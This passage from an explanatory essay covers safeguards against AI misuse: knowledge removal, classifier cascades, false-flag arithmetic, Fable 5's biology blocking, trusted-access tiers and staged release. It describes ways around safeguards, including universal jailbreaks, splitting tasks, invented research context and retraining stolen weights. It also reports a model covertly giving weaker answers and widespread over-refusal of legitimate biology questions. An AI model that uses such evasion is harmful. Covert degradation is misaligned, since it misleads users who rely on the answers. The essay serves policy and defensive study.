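Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as toxic language needs no precise knowledge. In two studies the paper cites, filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack.

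Removing dual-use facts from a model also takes them away from honest users. One WMDP question is about which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would need to know. A removable module or a restricted database could return the knowledge to such people, but only if the developer can identify them.

### The value for open-weight models

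Removal is best suited to rare, specialised facts that few people need for honest work and that a novice could not easily look up. Some details of virology and nuclear physics fit this description, but general chemistry and programming do not. If a model runs on its developer's servers, removal is one protection among several. It matters most for open-weight models, where it may be the only protection that takes real effort to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared training-data filters as a priority, along with ways to durably remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models.

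How much removal helps depends on the attacker. A novice who can't fine-tune a model, or has no suitable data, is left with a model that contains little knowledge of the subject. Removal would hardly slow down a well-equipped laboratory. The difficult case is a skilled person who restores the knowledge and posts the altered model online, where novices can download it. The altered models that Casper described show that people already remove refusals and share the results this way. Restoring weapons knowledge should require much scarcer data, so fewer people could do it, but everyone else could download the restored model once one person had posted it.

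## Can a model answer the useful request and refuse the dangerous one?

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can screen each request instead of removing dual-use knowledge from the model. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around this training, so some developers also use classifiers.

A classifier reads the request and scores how likely it is to be dangerous. If the score is below a threshold, the model starts to answer. A classifier then scores the answer as it appears and can cut it off. If either score is too high, the user gets a refusal or a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers instead. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones.

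### Classifiers trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. The researchers translate and reword these, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

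They worried mainly about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers and couldn't tell which were correct, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use.

The team invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved version refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic later said that participants in a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had found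 one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system stronger and reduced the computation it needs. They began with a classifier that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it took about 50% more computation than the earlier system. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which screened everything and passed on about a tenth. The lighter classifier can be allowed many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check.

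They further reduced the computation needed for the first check by using a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers internally. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to produce those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The final system screens every exchange with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a second probe combined with a classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which is about Google's models, discusses similar cascades and traces the idea to a 2001 object-detection system whose first layer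 needed little computing and quickly rejected most of the negatives.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within that scope, the extra computing that classifiers need no longer looks like a serious objection to using them. The number of harmless requests they flag is a harder problem, especially when the rules are broad.

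### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000,000 biology requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and misses 5, but it also stops 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

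In general, let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching more of the dangerous requests barely changes the result. A filter that caught all 100 would still be right less than 1% of the time. Cutting the false flags makes a much bigger difference:

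| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The formula also helps explain why two stages work well. Suppose a first check that uses little compute forwards all 100 dangerous requests and a tenth of the harmless ones to a classifier that uses more. About 1 in 1,000 of the requests reaching the classifier are then dangerous, instead of 1 in 10,000, which makes its task much easier.

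Most flags are wrong, but how much that matters depends on what the developer does with them. Banning an account because of a 1% chance of bad intent would be unfair, and investigating 10,000 flags to find 95 would be slow. Sending a request to a weaker model is much milder. If a dangerous answer does on average 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong flag, it is worth flagging any request whose chance of being dangerous is above about 1 in 1,000. But nobody knows the real ratio. Most dangerous requests would never lead to an attack, because the person asking would fail at some later step, but the few that did could be catastrophic.

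The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is also less reassuring than the same figure in the table, because it is a share of all traffic, most of which probably has nothing to do with weapons or biology. If biology made up 2% of the traffic and attracted all of the flags, the system would be flagging 2.5% of biology requests.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used classifiers much more broadly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. (Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted users.) Previously, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. At the launch, the company said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want the model's help and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how a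 genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without explicit training for the task. This skill, too, could be used both to develop gene therapies and to design dangerous viruses.

Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with flagged cybersecurity requests and with suspected attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Users saw a notice whenever this happened. Anthropic said that these safeguards together triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

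That average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". If the total was still under 5%, biology must have been a small share of use. Anthropic says it didn't refine the classifier first because that would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

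*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards led it to refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, an outside testing company. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they switch on fallback, which sends flagged questions to Opus 4.8, so Vals AI could score the model both ways. On a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93% with fallback and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. For exam questions, fallback saves most of the value that refusals would lose.

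Diverting work to another model may preserve less of the benefit on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did entirely itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may have been harder.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test by a writer using the handle seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked nothing in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

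The writer ran this test once, in June 2026, through a single program, and picked five of the eight subjects because they were in or near the restricted areas. The test therefore can't show how often ordinary users were blocked. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could also be due to chance. But the results fit Anthropic's description of a filter that blocked almost everything in biology.

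The safeguards can also inconvenience people whose requests are harmless. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests even if the model has produced no output. A researcher may therefore be charged for a harmless question that the filter blocks.

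### Hidden limits and an apology

A much smaller restriction caused more anger. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model would, without notifying users, give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

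Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen the imbalance of power. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

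The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

The company's reasoning makes sense if only the frequency of a safeguard's mistakes matters, but it ignores how much damage each one does. A user who sees a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. Users who know this can happen also have some reason to doubt the model's other answers.

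### What the later versions changed

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could help people with lab results, symptoms and coursework much more often, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

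Fable 5.1, released in September, had the same division in biology. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model let users search for software flaws but not develop exploits, and cyber interventions per session in the company's coding tool fell by about 60%. Defenders therefore can't use it to confirm a flaw with a working exploit.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the changes addressed a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Users who switch to a model with weaker safeguards regain the benefit, but attackers can switch to that model too.

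In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Combined with the earlier reduction in biology blocks (0.15 × 0.6), this suggests that they had fallen to about 9% of their launch level in five months. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic may not have measured both changes the same way. Most biology research tasks remained blocked.

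Fewer blocks are evidence of better separation only if the filter still stops as many dangerous requests. A developer could cut blocks by 85% just by raising the threshold for blocking. Anthropic says it checked that the August classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, and that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. But the August announcement contains no figure for how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers missed. The reduction in false alarms is therefore much better documented than the claim that it did not reduce safety.

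### The research that stays blocked

The remaining restrictions apply to work that some of the largest hopes for AI depend on. Amodei's forecast of decades of biological progress in a few years depends much more on work like discovering drugs and designing molecules than on explaining blood tests. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, can do work that is restricted in the public model. It designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and nearly 50% of its designs worked when outside organizations tested them. Anthropic says 10–15% is typical.

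Counting sessions can therefore badly understate the benefit lost to safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of sessions are biology research and that each is worth 50 times as much as an ordinary session. In every 100 sessions, the two research sessions are worth 100 units and the other 98 are worth 98, so research accounts for about half the total benefit. Refusing all research requests would lose that half, yet the developer could truthfully say that its safeguards trigger in only 2% of sessions. If a fallback model answered those requests and supplied 80% of their value, the loss would be about 10% of the total.

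When the fallback model is good, a restriction takes less away from honest users, but it may also protect less. On a protein-design test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. If the public could fall back to a model that good, researchers would lose little on this kind of task, but so would an attacker who wanted the same skill. Fallback works best when the weaker model can do most honest work but fails at the dangerous steps. Anthropic says that Opus 5, which takes the flagged biology requests, can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. It is harder to tell how much less it helps honest researchers.

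### What a request doesn't reveal

Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because the words of a request often don't show whether it is dangerous. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a blood pressure drug they developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker might send the same question about growing a virus, and a filter that receives only the question has to treat them alike. If 999 of the 1,000 people who send it are honest, the developer has to either refuse everyone or also help the one who isn't.

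Extra context in a request helps only if it is true. An attacker can invent an explanation of a project's purpose that is as good as a real researcher's. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

An attacker can split a dangerous task into harmless parts. Much of the work in a weapons project might be ordinary laboratory technique, and questions about it need not look suspicious. A filter that checks each conversation separately could miss the pattern. A stricter filter might catch the parts, but only by blocking help with the same techniques for everyone else.

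Anthropic responded by storing all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic retain the puzzles. Anthropic has since developed a system for business customers that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and still checks it for misuse.

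Testers still find gaps in these defences, and Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and laborious that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That approach depends on seeing enough of what an attacker is doing. A company that monitors only its own models may see just a few harmless-looking questions if the attacker has asked the rest elsewhere.

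## Can dangerous capabilities be given only to people who will use them well?

*Trusted access* means giving vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get. Filtering questions about growing a virus can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker, but a developer can find out who its users are before they ask.

In the earlier case, one of the 1,000 people who would send the same question is dishonest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vetting admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of dishonest ones. The chance that an admitted user is dishonest then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. If vetting admitted half of the dishonest applicants, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 1,800. The approach therefore depends on how hard it is for a dishonest person to pass as trustworthy.

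### From structured access to differential access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the general idea of letting people use a trained model without giving them a file they can copy. Shevlane argued that sharing part of the information about a dual-use technology rarely works, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can instead decide who uses it and for what. It can also watch for abuse, cut off users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

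With these controls, a developer can also keep knowledge that filtering would remove from the model. In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could strip medicine out of the training text, or it could just turn away users who want diagnoses. He added that such rules do little unless the developer also stops people from altering the model or building their own copy.

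*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies this to cybersecurity and calls it *differential access*, which means shaping access to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It proposes open access for low-risk capabilities, managed access for medium-risk ones, and access for a select few defenders when the risk is highest. A developer that denies everyone access may mostly be depriving defenders, because attackers may steal a model, build one, or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier.

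The proposal ranks defenders by how much depends on them and by how securely they can handle the tools. A defender can rank high on the first and low on the second. A small water utility, for example, may be vital to its town but have no security staff. One suggested remedy is for a government or developer to run the strongest model itself and carry out test attacks for such defenders. The utility would get a list of its weaknesses without getting access to the model.

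### What a vetted user gets

Anthropic began the best-known programme of this kind in April 2026. The company's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organizations would get Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. For most of these organizations, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

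Each restricted Mythos model since June 2026 has been the same model as a public Fable version, so Anthropic can lift safeguards one subject at a time. For example, it planned to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cyber blocks still on.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies for each tier and how Claude Opus 5.5 performed under each tier's safeguards in 50 attempts at simulated multi-stage cyber operations.

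| Access | Who can have it | What they can do | Attempts at simulated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Review code, find flaws in their own source code | Safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also analyse malware, investigate incidents, confirm flaws | Safeguards stepped in on 46; the other 4 succeeded |
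| Red Team | Approved organizations only | Also attack systems they have permission to test | No blocks; 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organizations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also test power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | No separate run |

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, about the same as the Red Team result. Safeguards still block Red Team users from actions such as deploying ransomware, but for most offensive work the users' trustworthiness is now the main protection. Participants may attack only systems they have permission to test, but a model can't easily distinguish a client's network from a victim's. The test measures attacks, so it doesn't show how well the Defense tier works for someone analysing malware.

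Applicants must provide more evidence for higher tiers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the Defense tier requires proof of identity, while Red Team users need company verification, controlled credentials and a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic keeps records of use to look for abuse, although customers who already had permission to use its newest models without data retention can keep that arrangement for now. Anthropic says that once the records move to customers' own servers, customers will by default do any human review themselves. This protects privacy, but it could leave a dishonest organization to review its own use.

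OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. On a set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself still refused almost all of the requests. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors use and requires legal declarations, and from September it also required individual users to have physical security keys.

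Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates, and that OpenAI had just delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in testing. OpenAI launched Astra in September, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Daybreak customers got it first. OpenAI's launch announcement says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and Daybreak will offer looser safeguards.

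Biologists got access later. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme developed with the US government, but did not say how many. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

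### What defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, and that its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of these are of high or critical severity. The partner figure comes from only 33 survey responses, and organizations sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but this estimate is extrapolated from the partners who answered, who may well be the ones with the most to report.

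Far fewer of the flaws have been fixed. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws if each patch fixed one, though the count is probably incomplete.

Outsiders have been able to check more of the open-source work. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some overloaded volunteers had asked it to slow down.

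In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence from Epoch AI and the curl maintainers suggests he may be right about that, but Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws was clearer.

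Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records almost five months after the launch. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Of 26,153 findings, the main record listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity still thinks AI is very useful for finding flaws. But even the higher count of fixes is under 2% of the findings. The 90-day window no longer explains most of the gap between findings and fixes, because people had yet to check and report about nine in ten of the findings.

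Repairs go faster when the people who own the code do the work. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Open-source software therefore probably lacks people to check and repair flaws more than it lacks access to the strongest model. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project tries to address this shortage of people. TestingCatalog reports that more than 30 projects have joined and that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches with the maintainers.

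OpenAI also reports finding over 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't name the system. They can check one flaw it reported in the Chrome browser, because Google has fixed it and given it a public ID number.

### Eighteen days in June

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported for Semafor that the US government directed Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to limit its most powerful models to US nationals. The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

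CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, it said, it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The directive came from the Commerce Department, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, which draws on the Associated Press. Anthropic later said the government's concerns followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

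According to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the controls were lifted on 30 June, 18 days after they began. Anthropic then restored both models, but at first it offered Mythos 5 only to US organizations that the government had approved.

The episode confirms Shevlane's point that a developer can withdraw a model it hosts, and within hours. But withdrawal can be crude. The reported concern was about Fable 5's safeguards, yet the defenders Anthropic had vetted lost access to Mythos 5 as well. A developer that had already recorded its users' nationalities could have obeyed the directive without cutting off Americans, although foreign defenders would still have lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they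 need such controls.

### Ways around the vetting

A trustworthy organization may employ someone who isn't, or lose its password to a thief. Suppose that each vetted organization has a 0.5% chance per year of a serious failure like this, and that the failures are independent. With n organizations, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is about 22% for 50 organizations and 63% for 200. The 0.5% is invented, but the risk grows with the programme whatever the figure. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users some failures are practically certain, so the developer needs monitoring that catches abuse early as well as good checks at the start. There may already have been a failure of some kind. A headline at VKTR says that an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's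 most dangerous AI days after its launch.

Vetting users can't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, so OpenAI also advises defenders to keep models with reduced safeguards away from the open internet and sensitive systems.

Someone who stole the model's parameters would avoid all the vetting. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the thief would have the restricted version whichever one they took. The classifiers are separate systems, so the stolen parameters would not include them, and further training could remove most of the model's own refusals.

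An attacker can also copy a model without stealing it, by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each user can ask, but Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, which would get around such limits. Anthropic passes suspected attempts to a weaker model. It has also stopped new accounts on its developer service from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning, which had exposed reasoning that Anthropic meant to hide.

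Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they protect only the restricted version. The public version won't answer questions about building exploits, so a copy trained on its answers would not directly learn how to build them. The copy might still pick up general programming skill, which Anthropic believes led to the hacking ability.

Rivals can also catch up without copying anyone. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but it can't keep a capability from attackers permanently.

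### Who waits, and who decides

The admission rules favour large, established organizations. Individual researchers can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that even the lower tier requires a paid plan. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organizations at first. A small university laboratory in a poor country might fail to qualify because of its location, budget and security.

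Restricting access could cause a large loss in biology. Anthropic says its protein design experts sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and found strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. The company was testing its own product. If the gain is even half that size, laboratories inside the programme will pull well ahead of those outside.

Developers can help some of the people who would use a dangerous capability well by sharing a model's results instead of access to the model. Shevlane notes that DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of coronavirus proteins before they could use the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a similar arrangement, in which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches. Sharing results works for code that a customer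 can hand over, but not for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which questions will matter.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders get the best tools. Several Glasswing partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could also give them an advantage over competitors. The US government's role in choosing users adds a public check, but defenders in other countries have no say in it.

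Shevlane anticipated the objection that controlled access concentrates power. He replied that handing out a technology freely doesn't necessarily spread power, because those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most from it. Free access to AI surveillance, for example, wouldn't let employees use it on their boss. Open access also leaves nobody able to set common rules for how people use the technology. He thought governments or independent bodies, rather than developers, could set the terms of access. Anthropic has also said that an independent body might be the ideal home for its large-scale security work in the medium term, though it still ran the expanded programme itself in October.

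The strongest defence of these programmes is that the alternative may be access for nobody. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. If so, denying access to the first 50 organizations would not have helped the small laboratories, and would have left more flaws in software they also use. This is a reason to have a restricted programme, but it doesn't justify any particular admission rules. Anthropic could reserve places for poorer countries, waive fees or let an outside panel hear appeals without opening the model to everyone.

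## Does releasing in stages give defences time to arrive?

Giving defenders a powerful tool first helps only if they can finish their work before attackers get something similar. *Staged release*, which means widening access to a model in steps with a check before each one, is meant to give them that time.

Staged release also lets a developer learn from limited use before wide use. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of showing the problem, but a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. If the problem appears, the developer can fix it before millions of people run into it. Even when the developer has nothing left to learn, defenders still need time to repair software.

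### From GPT-2 to capability thresholds

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. In February it published only a small version and warned that people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text, but GPT-2 was probably too weak for the delay to have prevented much harm.

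OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size. Developers now rely more on *capability thresholds*, which describe a dangerous ability and the safeguards that a model with that ability requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help novices make a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert make a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it develops a Critical one.

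Thresholds link precautions to what a model can do, which is more sensible than linking them to its size. But the tests are often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Developers also write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Perhaps the largest gap is that thresholds cover the developer's safeguards and not the outside world's defences, so a company can meet every requirement on release day while hospitals and water utilities are as exposed as before.

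### How a capability spreads

The *adaptation window* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that it closes because chips provide more computing per dollar and better algorithms need less computing to reach the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the cost of training a $100 million model fell at the same rate, it would be about $7 million after two years and $500,000 after four.

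The same improvements also let the richest developers train better models than before, so they tend to reach each new capability first. The usual sequence then has four steps:

1. A leading developer trains a model with a dangerous capability and finds it in testing.
2. The developer restricts the model and lets some defenders use it.
3. Costs fall, and other developers train models that are about as capable.
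4. One of them publishes its model's parameters, and anyone can then use the capability without safeguards.

Publishing a model's parameters lets others use it without paying to train it, so the time to prepare defences can run out long before an ordinary attacker could afford to train such a model.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can track the most capable models by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year. Restricting it forever would mean policing smaller and smaller computers, which Toner thinks would be ineffective and a threat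 to freedom. She would accept a limited delay and use it to prepare.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Governments can help avoid cyberattacks on infrastructure by agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders. Operators can defend themselves with AI tools and shared warnings, and can limit the damage from successful attacks with backup systems and repair plans. Once a power grid can survive an attack, a developer can release more of the capability at the same level of risk, so people give up fewer of its benefits to avoid the harm.

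Some notation shows what has to happen in time. Let L be the number of months between a capability's first appearance and the point at which attackers can use it. Defenders start work in month s and need D months. If s + D is greater than L, they are exposed for

s + D − L months.

Toner's proposals would change two of these terms. Developers can lengthen L by delaying the release of open-weight models. Better forecasting reduces s and can even make it negative, because defenders can start before the capability exists.

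### How long the window is

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the gap at four to eight months, using other organizations' data.

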